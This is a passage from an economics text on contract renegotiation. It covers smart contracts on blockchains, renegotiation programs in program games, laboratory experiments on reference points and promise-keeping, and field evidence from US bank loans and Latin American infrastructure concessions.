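In *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, Holden and Malani (2019) proposed replacing the outsider with a smart contract, a self-executing program like those in the section on monopoly. It would run on a blockchain, a record that many computers share and that is extremely expensive to alter.

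In an invented example, Apple can spend 5 to raise the value of a piece of glass by 8, and its supplier Corning can spend 5 to cut the cost of making it by 6. If they later split the gains equally, neither recovers its 5. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey designed a contract that gets both to invest. With these numbers, its default deal has Corning deliver with probability 5/6, so investing lowers Corning's expected cost by 5/6 × 6 = 5, which just covers its investment. But the contract gives Apple a single final offer, so it works only if Apple cannot make another after Corning rejects the first.

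Holden and Malani would have the program fine Apple for a second offer. If the fine went to Corning, it would distort Corning's incentives, and if it went to a named outsider, the parties could try to make a deal with that person. The program therefore sends the money to randomly generated accounts and publishes their keys, so anyone on the network can take it. Apple and Corning can't bribe the recipients in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. A court can't reverse the payment either. If it ordered Corning to compensate Apple, the program could add the same amount to the fine.

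The parties must have enough money to pay the fine, and an innocent mistake, such as emailing a draft offer, could trigger it. The code also doesn't remove small doubts about what the other party knows, which can disrupt mechanisms in which the parties send messages in turn. Brzustowski and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that whoever issues a smart contract can replace it.

### The second contract

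Even if nobody can change the program, the parties can write another contract that offsets it. Suppose the program makes a buyer pay 15 for a good, but she could have forced the price down to 5 if she and the seller had been free to bargain. They also trade a second good, normally for 40. She can pay the 15, as the program requires, and recover the extra 10 by demanding the second good for 30.

Holden and Malani saw this problem and suggested fining the parties for any second trade, or for a second trade at a lower price. The first rule would block honest business, and the second would punish a seller whose costs had fallen. They also suggested giving the program access to the parties' messages and bank accounts. The parties might agree to this at the start, when both want the commitment to hold, but as Holden and Malani acknowledge, the program would miss in-person conversations and accounts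 at banks that don't allow such access.

Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, doubts that a blockchain can prevent renegotiation when the stakes are high enough for the parties to go to court. He applies the technology to a smaller problem, in which a buyer orders a product from a stranger abroad and no court can cheaply check its quality. The right product costs the seller 10 and is worth 30 to the buyer. A bad one costs 5 and is worth nothing. The price is 15, and both put money in escrow, meaning that the program holds it until the deal is over. The contract then works as follows:

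1. If the buyer says the product is good, the program pays the seller 15.
2. If she says it is bad, the seller can take it back and pay her 6, or challenge her.
3. If the seller challenges, she pays him 6 and then chooses between keeping the product for 10 and returning it for 6. If she returns it, the seller also pays 12 to a third party.

A buyer who lies about a good product will keep it after the challenge, because it is worth 30 to her. She then pays 16 in total, 1 more than if she had been honest. If the product is bad, she will return it, so challenging her would cost the seller 12 overall, compared with 6 for simply taking it back. Both therefore tell the truth, and the seller ships the right product.

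The parties would rather not give 12 to a third party, but Gans argues that they can't enforce a side agreement to avoid it. If they could enforce agreements between themselves, they wouldn't have needed the mechanism. This is a good argument about strangers who trade once and have only the courts to rely on. It is weaker if the parties can write the side agreement in code too, because the technology that makes the first contract enforceable would then enforce the side agreement as well.

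A commitment is therefore safe if the parties can't make a side agreement, or if an outsider would lose from one and can object. Such an outsider is hard to find. In the option contract from the section on investment, for example, the buyer lets her option to buy at 15 lapse and then offers almost nothing for the good. A bank that had lent the seller 8 for the investment would dislike this, but it would consent because by then it too would prefer a late sale to none.

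A commitment is harder to renegotiate when it involves many outsiders. A shop that has promised refunds to earlier customers if it cuts its price could pay them a little to waive the promise, and they would gain if the shop would otherwise not cut its price. But the shop would need a waiver from every customer, and each would rather hold out for the full refund while the others signed. Random recipients of a fine would not hold out in this way, since they don't know they have anything to lose until the money arrives.

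### Programs that renegotiate

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. In 1984, Preston McAfee described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, each gets 2 even in a single round, and a player who switched to any other program would get at most 0.

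This works because the players agree on what they want the programs to do. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies cases in which they don't. For example, two people use AI assistants to schedule a meeting in one of three slots. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of (3, 1), slot 2 gives (1, 3) and slot 3 gives (1, 1). If the assistants choose different slots, the two people don't meet and both get 0. This may happen if each person submits a program that insists on their own favourite slot, believing that the other's program will give way.

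They can instead submit renegotiation programs. Each consists of a default program, such as "always choose slot 1", and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with ones that are at least as good for both players. The program goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
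3. It applies its own rule and the other program's rule to that outcome.
4. If both rules give the same replacement, it plays its part in that. Otherwise it does what its default would have done.

If the defaults clash and both rules replace a clash with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players are always willing to add such a rule to their default if they are certain that nobody will punish them for it. Not punishing means that if the programs don't end up renegotiating, the other program responds as it would have to the default alone. Adding the rule then either changes nothing or leads to an outcome at least as good for both players.

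The players still have to choose the same replacement, which could restart their original disagreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list several outcomes it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players.

This guarantees each player at least the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game the efficient outcomes run from (3, 1) to (1, 3), so the minimum is 1 for each player. After a clash, player 1 can safely add every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1. Player 2 does the reverse, and the lists overlap at (1, 1). Player 1's additions give player 2 no more than the worst efficient outcome, so player 2 has no new reason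 to stop accepting slot 1. If player 1 had added an outcome that gave player 2 a payoff of 2, player 2 might have held out for it.

The guarantee requires both players to be certain that the other program won't respond to these additions by withdrawing anything it would otherwise have accepted. They must also include an extra outcome whenever doing so doesn't make them worse off. Finally, they must be able to read each other's code perfectly, which is a strong assumption for AI agents built on language models. Even then, they may end up with barely more than the minimum after many rounds of renegotiation. The guarantee is useless in the prisoner's dilemma, because one efficient outcome gives a player −1, which is less than the payoff from mutual defection.

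In this setting, the players commit in advance to a way of revising the outcome, and the revision helps both. But DiGiovanni and colleagues hold the default programs fixed when they compare results, and the prospect of renegotiation may change which defaults players choose. If a clash will end in slot 3, a player who gives way gets 1 and a player who insists gets at least 1. Both may then insist and get (1, 1), when otherwise one might have given way, resulting in (3, 1). This is a milder version of the problem with forgiving a defector.

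### When to rule out changes

Preventing renegotiation also prevents useful changes. Suppose a ban on renegotiation secures a surplus of S, but with probability q something unexpected happens and the parties lose F because they can't adapt. The ban is then worthwhile if S > qF. In the hold-up example, the investment adds 12 in value and costs 8, so S = 4. If F = 20, the ban is worthwhile only when q is below 0.2. The parties gain 2 on average from the ban at q = 0.1 and lose 2 at q = 0.3. Holden and Malani likewise recommend a complete ban only if the expected cost of hold-up exceeds that of inflexibility.

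A clause that permits only some changes can do better. If it allowed three quarters of the useful changes and still prevented hold-up, the expected loss would fall from 20q to 5q, and the clause would be worthwhile up to q = 0.8.

Such a clause needs a test that separates useful changes from hold-up. American courts already try to do this by enforcing changes that respond fairly to unforeseen circumstances and rejecting those made under improper threats. It is difficult to establish what happened, as in the dispute over the Alaskan fishermen's nets. Gans, drawing on work by Jesse Bull and Joel Watson, points out that it matters who has the evidence. If a contract lets a buyer pay less after a flood, she should be able to prove the flood happened, with evidence that wouldn't exist otherwise. If only the seller had the proof, he would withhold it. Sensors can supply evidence of some events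 directly to a program, but digital records are often easier to fake than physical ones.

An imperfect test can still protect the investment. Suppose the seller spends 8 to adapt the good and expects 15 for it, but with probability e the buyer passes off hold-up as a permitted change and pays nothing. The seller still invests if 15(1 − e) > 8, which means e must be below about 47%.

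## Laboratory experiments with people

Most of the theorems assume that people will replace a plan whenever doing so would benefit them all, and that everyone foresees this. Experimenters can test these assumptions separately because they set the payoffs and decide when the players may talk.

### Forgiveness and reproach in a pricing game

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, designed a game in which the freedom to renegotiate should end all cooperation. Two players each choose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. The second period stands for the rest of a long relationship, so its payoffs are larger. If both choose the high price in the first period, each earns 60. If one chooses the medium price instead, that player earns 114 and the other loses 24. In the second period, neither player can gain by departing alone from a price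 that both have chosen. Each earns 30 if both choose the low price, 90 if both choose the medium and 120 if both choose the high. The table shows what a player can earn over both periods when the other starts with the high price.

| First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the high price | Both choose high | 60 + 120 = 180 |
| Cheats with the medium price | Both choose low | 114 + 30 = 144 |
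| Cheats with the medium price | Both choose medium | 114 + 90 = 204 |
| Cheats with the medium price | Both choose high | 114 + 120 = 234 |

Only the threat of the low price in the second period deters cheating in the first, and after any cheating both players would gain by agreeing not to carry it out. The game has the same structure as Ray's two-round example in the first section. Penance is also impossible, because no outcome in the second period pays the victim more than the 120 from forgiving. Players who can talk between the periods should therefore always agree on the high price in the second, and so always cheat in the first.

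The 346 participants, undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, played 20 rounds of this game with a new partner each time. Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth, 86% chose the low price in the first period and 4% the high one. Cooper and Kühn then divided the participants into five treatments:

- Some continued without communication, and cooperation all but disappeared.
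- Some could propose first-period prices from a fixed menu. Cooperation rose at first and then collapsed.
- For others, the menu also covered what to do in the second period if somebody cheated. Cooperation collapsed again, and by round 20 only 12% chose the high price.
- Some could chat freely before the first period. The share choosing the high price fell until round 17 and then recovered to 72% by round 20.
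- The rest could chat before each period and so renegotiate. Here cooperation was highest, and it never declined.

The fuller menu failed because players used it to make threats that were too mild. Nine in ten of their explicit threats were to answer cheating with the medium price, which lowers the cheater's payoff by 30 after a gain of 54. In free conversation, every explicit threat was to answer with the low price. When players could chat only at the start, receiving such a threat made them about 26 percentage points less likely to cheat. This supports the ordinary theory of repeated games, in which cooperation depends on a punishment that both sides understand.

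The result for the last treatment contradicts only the final step of the prediction, because most players kept their agreements even though cheating was profitable. Victims did forgive more when they could talk again. After a partner broke an agreement to charge the high price, 65% of victims still chose it in the second period, compared with 45% when players could chat only at the start. In the last five rounds, the figures were 75% and 39%. Players seem to have expected this forgiveness, since they threatened to punish cheating with the low price in 14% of opening conversations when they couldn't talk later, but in less than 2% when they could. Forgiveness made cheating profitable, as the theory predicts, and by rounds 15 and 16, breaking an agreement earned a player 35 points more on average than keeping it.

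Cooper and Kühn think this was because the second chat also let victims tell the cheat off. Of those cheated, 73% did so, often rudely. One wrote, "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." Victims lose nothing by reproaching a cheat and may find it satisfying, so, as with penance, they have no reason to waive the punishment. The payoff table doesn't include reproaches, so predictions based on it don't account for them.

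However, the evidence that reproaches deter cheating is indirect. Twenty of the 76 players in this treatment received at least one reproach. They broke 49% of their agreements overall and 52% after a reproach, so reproaches did not reduce their cheating. The other 56 players broke 2%. Cooper and Kühn suppose that these players feared a reproach, though none of them had received one. A follow-up experiment gives the idea some support. When players could renegotiate only by choosing from a menu of messages that included no reproaches, renegotiation neither helped nor hurt cooperation. Cooper and Kühn add that Andersson and Wengström, in a similar experiment with fixed messages, found less cooperation when players could renegotiate, as the theory predicts.

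### A contract that should have been useless

In the hold-up game from the section on investment, a seller can spend 8 to raise a good's value to one buyer from 10 to 22. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) ran an experiment with 960 participants to test which contracts protect such an investment. The amounts were in euros, and each pair played once. Yao and colleagues, who later had language models play the game, give the results for four of the treatments. The totals include pairs in which someone declined to take part or to sign.

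| Arrangement | Prediction | Pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | No investment | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price of 15 | No investment | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Buyer's option at 15, with no later sale | Investment | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |
| Buyer's option at 15, or she names a new price | No investment | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |

The option that ruled out a later sale did best, as predicted. Allowing renegotiation, in which the buyer could name a new price, reduced investment by 24 percentage points. Che and Hausch's theory of investments that benefit the partner implies that the renegotiable option should do no better than having no contract, but investment was 26 points higher with the option than without a contract.

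Fairness could explain why two sellers in five invested without a contract, since they may have trusted the buyer to share the gain, but it doesn't easily explain why more invested with a renegotiable option. In both cases the buyer can name any price once the seller has invested, so a buyer who cares about the seller's payoff should be equally generous in both. Something about the contract must have changed what buyers were willing to do, or at least what sellers expected. The change needn't be large, because a seller who expects either 15 or almost nothing will invest if he thinks the chance of getting 15 is above 53%.

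Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract may have served as a reference point, an idea Hart and Moore proposed in 2008. On this view, the parties learn from a contract what they are entitled to, as well as what a court will enforce. A buyer who lets the option lapse and offers 1 then takes away something the seller had come to regard as his. She may be reluctant to do this, and he may refuse the offer out of anger, which costs him 1 and her 21.

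A simpler possible explanation is that the option only reminded people that a price of 15 would split the gains equally, at 7 each. None of the four treatments included the number 15 without putting it in a contract, so the results can't separate the effect of the contract from the effect of the number.

### Contracts as reference points

In Hart and Moore's theory, each party feels entitled to the best outcome that the contract permits. People who get less feel cheated and retaliate in ways that a court can't detect, such as doing careless work, which Hart and Moore call shading. A flexible contract, which leaves the price to be settled later, encourages shading because the two sides hope for different prices. A rigid contract with a single price avoids this disappointment but can't adapt when circumstances change.

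Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, tested this on 692 students in Zurich. Each round of their experiment has four steps:

1. The buyer chooses a rigid or a flexible contract. Sellers then compete in an auction, which sets either the fixed price or the bottom of a price range that goes up to 140.
2. Chance sets the seller's production cost, which is 20 with a probability of 80% and otherwise 80.
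3. Under a flexible contract, the buyer picks a price from the range. Under a rigid one, they trade at the fixed price, but only if the cost is low.
4. The seller delivers normal quality, worth 140 to the buyer, or low quality, worth 100. Low quality costs the seller 5 more, so a seller interested only in money never chooses it.

When costs were low, sellers with rigid contracts received 40.7 on average and shaded 6% of the time. Sellers with flexible contracts received 48.7 and shaded 23% of the time. The better-paid sellers retaliated more often, which is hard to explain if people care only about how the money is finally divided. When buyers could announce in advance what they planned to pay, shading under flexible contracts fell to 12%, still well above the 4% under rigid ones.

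In another treatment, the buyer could discard the contract after learning the cost and set any price that covered it. She didn't need the seller's consent, so this is unilateral revision rather than renegotiation. The test is still demanding, because a contract that one side can freely discard doesn't restrict anything. Shading under rigid contracts with low costs was again 6%. Sellers knew that the buyer could have raised the price, but they didn't seem to resent her keeping to the agreement.

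Sellers resented being paid less than the contract promised, and they shaded more than half the time when buyers cut the agreed price. Buyers did this in only about one contract in twenty, so the figure rests on few cases. When the cost turned out to be high, buyers with rigid contracts usually raised the price so that trade could go ahead. Sellers then shaded 15% of the time, about as often as under flexible contracts.

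Buyers who could revise did best by signing a rigid contract and changing it only when necessary, earning 85.4 on average compared with 80.8 from flexible contracts. Flexible contracts did worse because building in the changes raised the sellers' hopes even when no change was needed. This result conflicts with the principle, from the section on hidden information, that parties who can write a complete contract lose nothing by including every useful change from the start. Fehr and colleagues suggest that the result may explain why firms seldom try to make their contracts hard to renegotiate.

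Part of the result may depend on who picks the contract. *To Choose or Not to Choose* (Erlei and Reinhold, 2012) repeated an earlier version of the experiment and added a treatment in which the buyer didn't choose the type of contract. It reports reference-point effects either way, but the pattern of shading differed substantially from that in the original experiment. One reason could be that choosing a flexible contract looks generous, since it lets the buyer pay more than the auction price. Sellers may be reacting to the buyer's apparent motives as well as to the contract.

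### The same bargain with and without a contract

Bartling and Schmidt (2012), in *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, studied changes that need both sides' consent, whereas the Zurich sellers couldn't refuse a revision. Their participants, students in Munich, agreed on a price for delivering a good on Wednesday. There was a 60% chance that another day would turn out to be the right one. The buyer valued the good at 100 on the right day and 50 on the wrong one. If the day had to change, the seller could ask for a markup on the agreed price. If the buyer refused, the original contract stood and the good arrived on Wednesday.

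In a second treatment, the pairs never sign a contract. They meet only after everyone knows the right day, and the experimenters give each pair the same fallback payoffs that signing created in the first treatment. The seller again proposes a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The payoffs and available moves at this stage are the same in both treatments, so players who care only about final payoffs should behave the same way in both. A purely self-interested seller would ask for a markup of 49 or 50 and get it.

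Sellers with a contract asked for an average markup of 14.9, compared with 27.0 for sellers without one. About a fifth of sellers with a contract asked for no markup, nearly always when the change didn't raise their costs. Buyers with a contract were also more likely to refuse a markup of 25 or less. They rejected 10 of 171, while buyers without a contract rejected 1 of 77.

Nearly all the theorems about investment assume that a contract influences later bargaining only by determining the default outcome, and Maskin and Moore make a similar assumption about mechanisms. Bartling and Schmidt kept the defaults and the possible gains the same, and the bargains still changed. If the old price also restrains a buyer who wants to pay less, that would help explain why Hoppe and Schmitz's sellers invested. The two experiments are not quite parallel, though, because Hoppe and Schmitz wrote the option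 contract themselves, while Bartling and Schmidt's participants negotiated their own price.

The main comparison had 46 participants in each treatment, split into only three groups that never mixed. The difference in markups is just significant at the 5% level if each group counts as one observation, which is the most cautious approach. Some sellers also dropped out of the contract treatment because they asked too much at the start. To check whether this could explain the gap, Bartling and Schmidt removed the highest 12% of markups from the treatment without contracts, and the average markup there was still 24.3.

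The experiment doesn't establish why contracts have this effect. Herweg and Schmidt's theory also predicts lower markups, but it assumes that buyers feel a price rise more keenly than an equally large improvement in the product, not that anyone feels entitled to anything. The results didn't support another prediction of Hart and Moore's theory, that a contract would have a stronger effect if competition had set its price, because the price would then be an objective measure of what each side contributes. When two sellers competed for the contract, the initial price fell from 64.3 to 24.8, but the average markup rose to 35.6, so buyers who had to renegotiate lost about half of what competition had saved them. The contract still reduced markups compared with a matching treatment without one, but by no more than it had without competition, and perhaps by less.

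### Asking to be let off a promise

If renegotiation is to undo a commitment, someone has to propose it. Krupka, Leider and Jiang (2021), in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, found that many people don't, even when asking costs them nothing. Their 282 participants played a game of trust:

1. Player A decides whether to trust player B. If A doesn't, each gets $2. At the same time, B may promise to roll a die for A's benefit. The promise comes too late to affect A's decision.
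2. If A trusts B, chance determines whether B will earn $4, $7 or $10 by rolling. Both players learn the amount.
3. If B rolls, A has a five in six chance of $10. If B doesn't roll, B gets $10 and A gets nothing.

In one treatment, B unexpectedly gets the chance to ask A to share the burden when rolling pays only $4 or $7. A can agree or refuse, and B then decides whether to roll. In the $4 case, if A agrees, B would get $7 for rolling, and A's chance of the $10 would fall from five in six to one in two.

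A self-interested B would never roll for less than $10, so neither the promise nor the request should make any difference. Of the Bs, 82% made the promise. When keeping it cost them $6 and they had no chance to renegotiate, 43% of those who had promised rolled the die, and none of the others did. When A accepted their request, Bs were nearly 35% more likely to roll. Some of that increase may be due to the lower cost of rolling on the new terms.

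Yet 45% of the Bs didn't ask when rolling paid $4, and 68% didn't ask when it paid $7. Asking couldn't lose them money, since a refusal left the payoffs unchanged and A couldn't punish them. Krupka and colleagues explain their silence by how a refusal affects the promise. They had participants rate, on a scale from −1 to 1, how appropriate it was to roll or not to roll in various situations, and paid them for matching someone else's rating. For a B who had promised and would earn $4, rolling scored 1.07 higher than not rolling. The gap grew to 1.37 if A had agreed to new terms and shrank to 0.46 if A had refused.

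People therefore thought that someone who refuses a reasonable request has less of a claim on the original promise. A person who intends to keep the promise anyway may prefer not to ask, because a refusal would make the sacrifice feel less worthwhile. The individual ratings fit this explanation. Participants who rolled without asking rated the promise almost as binding after a refusal as before it, so they would probably have rolled regardless. But participants gave these ratings after playing, and some may have chosen them to justify what they had done.

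The ratings also bear on the dispute about how to model failed negotiations. Miller and Watson assume that after a disagreement, players' behaviour doesn't depend on who proposed what or who turned it down. But a refusal mattered to these participants, at least when they judged what B owed A. Safronov and Strulovici allow for such reactions, although in their example the group punishes the person who proposes a change, whereas here the person who refuses one loses out.

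### Damages and fines

People sometimes respond to renegotiation as the theory predicts. Landeo and Spier (2015), in *Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism*, studied contracts under which a buyer owes her current seller damages if she switches to a new competitor. High damages can force the competitor to offer a lower price to compensate the buyer for what she will owe. But once the competitor has made its offer, the buyer and the seller may both gain by reducing the damages, just as player 2 and her friend, in the section on third parties, would cancel their contract. When participants could renegotiate, sellers more often proposed the lowest damages, and competitors more often offered the highest price.

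Participants find it harder to follow the theory when a contract requires several steps of reasoning. In principle, the truth-telling mechanisms of Maskin, Moore and Tirole can protect any investment if the parties can't renegotiate. Erlei and Roß (2014), in *Bounded Rationality as an Essential Ingredient of the Holdup Problem*, tried a simplified version on students at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany. The seller can spend 30 to raise the buyer's value from 50 to 100, and the buyer can spend 15 to cut the seller's cost from 30 to 10. The game then continues as follows:

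1. The buyer reports her value and the seller reports his cost. The two reports determine the price.
2. The seller can challenge the buyer's report. If he doesn't, the buyer can challenge his. A player whose report is challenged pays the challenger 60.
3. The challenged player then decides whether to trade at a test price. For the buyer this price is 60, which is worth accepting only if she values the good at 100. If her choice confirms her report, the seller pays a fine of 120 to the experimenters. A similar test applies to the seller.

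If both players reason perfectly and expect each other to do so, they will both invest and tell the truth, and neither will challenge the other. Each pair then earns 245 tokens a round, including 100 that each player gets for taking part. Erlei and Roß compared this with a much simpler game in which one player buys the other's firm and only the owner can invest. The smaller investment is then not made, so a pair can earn at most 240 tokens.

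The 40 students who used the mechanism earned €17.28 on average over ten rounds, and the 40 who traded firms earned €20.74. Both figures include a €3 fee for showing up. The 100 tokens that each student received every round were worth more than €15 over the ten rounds, so the average student who used the mechanism would have earned more by keeping the tokens and not playing.

The experimenters collected every fine, so the mechanism failed even with the commitment that Maskin and Tirole's argument requires, and renegotiation can't explain the failure. Erlei and Roß attribute it to mistakes, and they reproduced the main features of the students' behaviour with a model in which players sometimes err and allow for errors by others. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues found a similar weakness in theory. Large fines do no harm if nobody has to pay them, but they become very expensive when people make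 mistakes. However, the two games differ in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show which part of the mechanism caused the failure.

### Students, small stakes and short games

Cooper and Kühn's participants could gain at most about 42 cents by breaking an agreement to charge the high price, and Fehr and colleagues' sellers paid a third of a Swiss franc to deliver low quality. When so little money is at stake, people can easily afford to act on principle or out of spite. Larger sums don't make such behaviour disappear. Hoppe and Schmitz's sellers risked €8, and some of Krupka and colleagues' participants gave up $6 to keep a promise that nobody could enforce. But these sums are still too small for us to conclude that a firm would give up millions to avoid an angry complaint.

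Small stakes matter less when the aim is to test an assumption. In Cooper and Kühn's laboratory experiment, renegotiation did not destroy cooperation, even though the monetary payoffs implied that it would. This shows that something other than those payoffs can sustain cooperation, but not how often this happens in business.

Cooper and Kühn are cautious about applying their findings to companies. Cooperation held up because regular cheaters were a minority, and the proportions could be different among people who have risen through a firm. Managers may also treat broken promises as part of the game, as poker players treat bluffing, and they may care more about their colleagues' opinion than about a rival's. Some evidence suggests that traders also have scruples about renegotiation. Krupka and colleagues report that Iyer and Schoar ran field experiments in which they asked tailors to handle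 a rush order and vendors to cut the price of a custom order. Both groups often declined to renegotiate when the new terms would have seemed improper.

The length of an experiment can change its conclusion. If Cooper and Kühn had stopped at round 17, chat before the first period would have looked like another form of communication that fails after a promising start. Hoppe and Schmitz's pairs played only once, so sellers could not learn how buyers who are free to name a new price treat an adapted good. A seller who had lost his €8 might not invest again. Experimenters also usually give players a new partner each round to keep reputation from affecting the results. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes one of the main reasons firms honour informal agreements.

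Finally, the players in nearly all these games knew one another's payoffs. The results therefore have little bearing on the ratchet effect or the Coase conjecture, in which one side learns about the other and then uses that information against it.

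## Field evidence: corporate loans and public concessions

Companies sign legally enforceable contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars that last for years or decades. Under the renegotiation-proofness principle, parties who can write a complete contract never need to rewrite it, but companies and governments often rewrite their contracts.

### Bank loans

In *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) followed 1,000 loan agreements that US public companies signed with banks and other lenders between 1996 and 2005. The average loan was for $450 million over 3.3 years. These companies must report material changes to their debts, so Roberts and Sufi could search each borrower's later filings for a change in the amount, the interest rate or the repayment date. They ignored changes that the original contract provided for, such as a higher rate after a credit downgrade.

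| Original length of loan | Share renegotiated before it was due |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 27% |
| 1 to 3 years | 73% |
| 3 to 5 years | 94% |
| Over 5 years | 98% |

These figures leave out loans that were still running when the study ended and borrowers that stopped filing reports, mostly because another company bought them. On average, the first renegotiation came after about a year and a half, when 44% of the agreed term had passed. The changes were large. Where Roberts and Sufi had full details, the repayment date moved by an average of 2.1 years, the loan amount by $193 million and the interest rate by 0.64 percentage points, counting changes in either direction.

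They recorded only the first renegotiation of each loan, so they understate how often the terms change. In *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, Roberts (2011) finds that the parties to a typical bank loan renegotiate it five times, or once every nine months, and argues that frequent renegotiation is integral to bank lending.

Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations that Roberts and Sufi found had any connection with a missed payment or a broken condition. More than half of all the renegotiations increased the loan amount, and more than half gave the borrower longer to repay. About 28% clearly improved the borrower's terms, for example by lowering the interest rate without reducing the loan, and 15% clearly worsened them. In most of the rest, some terms improved while others worsened, or the new interest rate was not reported.

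New information predicted renegotiation much better than the borrower's characteristics at signing. Borrowers whose assets had grown were more likely to get additional credit, and those whose share price had risen were more likely to get better terms, probably because they could more easily raise money elsewhere. Borrowers were also less likely to get better terms when their banks had become more indebted.

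### Deciding in advance who can reopen the terms

A borrower that is doing well can usually force a renegotiation by threatening to repay the loan and borrow more cheaply elsewhere, since most of these loans carry no penalty for early repayment. A lender has no such threat when the borrower is doing badly, because the borrower would be happy to keep the old terms, which were set when it was a safer company.

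A covenant is a condition in a loan whose breach gives the lender the right to reopen the terms. Suppose a company owes 100 and promises to keep its debt below four times its annual cash flow. If its cash flow falls from 30 to 20, the ratio rises from 3.3 to 5, and the company is in breach even though it has made every payment. The lender can then demand early repayment and cancel any credit the company hasn't yet used. Even if it doesn't want to do either, it can ask for a higher interest rate or a smaller loan in return for not doing so. More than 95% of the loans in Roberts and Sufi's sample had financial covenants.

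About 73% also had a pricing grid, which raises or lowers the interest rate automatically as the borrower's finances change. Loans with pricing grids were no less likely to be renegotiated, but the grids affected what the parties agreed to. A fall in a borrower's cash flow made its terms more likely to worsen only if the loan had a grid based on cash flow. The automatic rise in the interest rate gives such a borrower a reason to negotiate, offering the lender something else, such as a smaller loan, in return for a lower rate.

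Roberts and Sufi interpret this as support for Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey's idea that a contract can shape later bargaining by fixing the default outcome. The evidence fits that idea, but borrowers and lenders choose these clauses themselves, perhaps because they already expect trouble with cash flow.

Loans with more lenders were not noticeably less likely to be renegotiated, which bears on whether involving many outsiders helps a commitment hold. Changing the amount or the interest rate often requires every lender's consent, and some of these loans had as many as 61 lenders. Roberts and Sufi suggest that the lenders' interests usually coincide, because most renegotiations happen when the borrower is doing well, and that banks which lend together repeatedly have little reason to hold out. Customers who each want a refund from a shop have no such relationship with one another.

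Luneva (2025) studied changes to covenants themselves, which Roberts and Sufi counted only when another term changed too. In a random sample of loans to US companies, the parties made a long-term change to a financial covenant in 28.9% of contracts, usually within a year of signing. The borrower had broken a covenant in 57.4% of these cases, so breaches seem to matter much more for changes to covenants than for changes to the main terms.

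Roberts concludes that borrowers accept such restrictive contracts because they can renegotiate them later. A company may agree not to buy other firms without the bank's permission because it expects to get permission for a sensible purchase. The possibility of renegotiation doesn't weaken the commitment much, because the bank can still refuse a purchase that would put its money at risk.

### Water, roads and power

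In a concession, a government gives a firm the right to run a public service for a fixed term, often 15 to 30 years. The firm invests and collects payments from users, and the government gets the assets back when the term ends. Latin American governments signed many such contracts in the 1990s. In *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, Guasch (2004) compiled a World Bank dataset of about 1,000 contracts from 1985 to 2000, and his tables cover 942 of them. He counted a contract as renegotiated if the parties made a significant change that the contract didn't already provide for, so scheduled price reviews didn't count.

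| Sector | Contracts | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 273 | 1% |
| Energy | 256 | 10% |
| Transport | 276 | 55% |
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 74% |

The first renegotiation came after only 2.2 years on average, and after 1.6 years in water and sanitation. Guasch attributes the differences between sectors partly to competition. If a telephone company threatens to leave, the government can usually find another, but a city can't easily replace its water company.

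Users often did badly from renegotiation, which raised prices in 62% of cases and lowered them in 19%. In 69% of cases, it let the firm delay promised investments. Guasch reports that firms asked for the changes in 61% of cases, governments in 26% and both together in 13%.

Governments made most of the requests in the part of the same dataset that *Renegotiation of concession contracts in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2008) studies more closely, which covers 307 transport and water concessions from 1989 to 2000. A companion paper, *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2006), reports that the parties renegotiated 162 of them, after 3.5 years on average. Governments asked in 94 cases, firms in 53 and both in 15. The choice of sectors doesn't explain the difference from the full dataset, because Guasch's own figures for transport and water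 also show firms asking in most cases. These records are therefore a poor guide to which side usually starts a renegotiation.

Of the renegotiations that governments began, 79% came after the first national election during the contract and before the second. A new government may refuse a price rise that its predecessor agreed to, or a mayor may cut tolls before a vote. However, 93 of the 94 cases were in Brazil and Mexico, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

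Guasch found that 17% of contracts were renegotiated where a regulatory agency already existed and 61% where none did. After allowing for several other differences between the contracts that could explain some of this gap, he estimated that having a regulator lowered the probability of renegotiation by 20 to 40 percentage points. A specialised agency can check a firm's claims about its costs and make it harder for politicians to interfere. Guasch and colleagues found that regulators also reduced renegotiations started by governments, especially where governance was weak. But they assumed that having a regulator was unrelated to other influences on the risk of renegotiation. A government that sets up an agency before signing contracts may also be more inclined to keep its word, in which case the estimates would overstate the agency's effect.

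### Bidding for a contract that will change

Governments usually hold an auction to find the firm that can provide a service most cheaply. Renegotiation can defeat this purpose. Suppose firm A can run a water system for 10 per customer and firm B for 12. If the price were final, A would win by bidding just under 12. But suppose A expects to raise the price by 1 after winning, while B has better political connections and expects to raise it by 4. A can then bid as low as 9 and B as low as 8. B wins with a bid just under 9 and then raises the price by 4, so customers pay almost 13 to the less efficient firm.

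The harm comes from the difference in the firms' expectations. If both expected to raise the price by 4 later, competition would make them lower their bids by the same amount. A would win by bidding just under 8, and customers would again pay almost 12.

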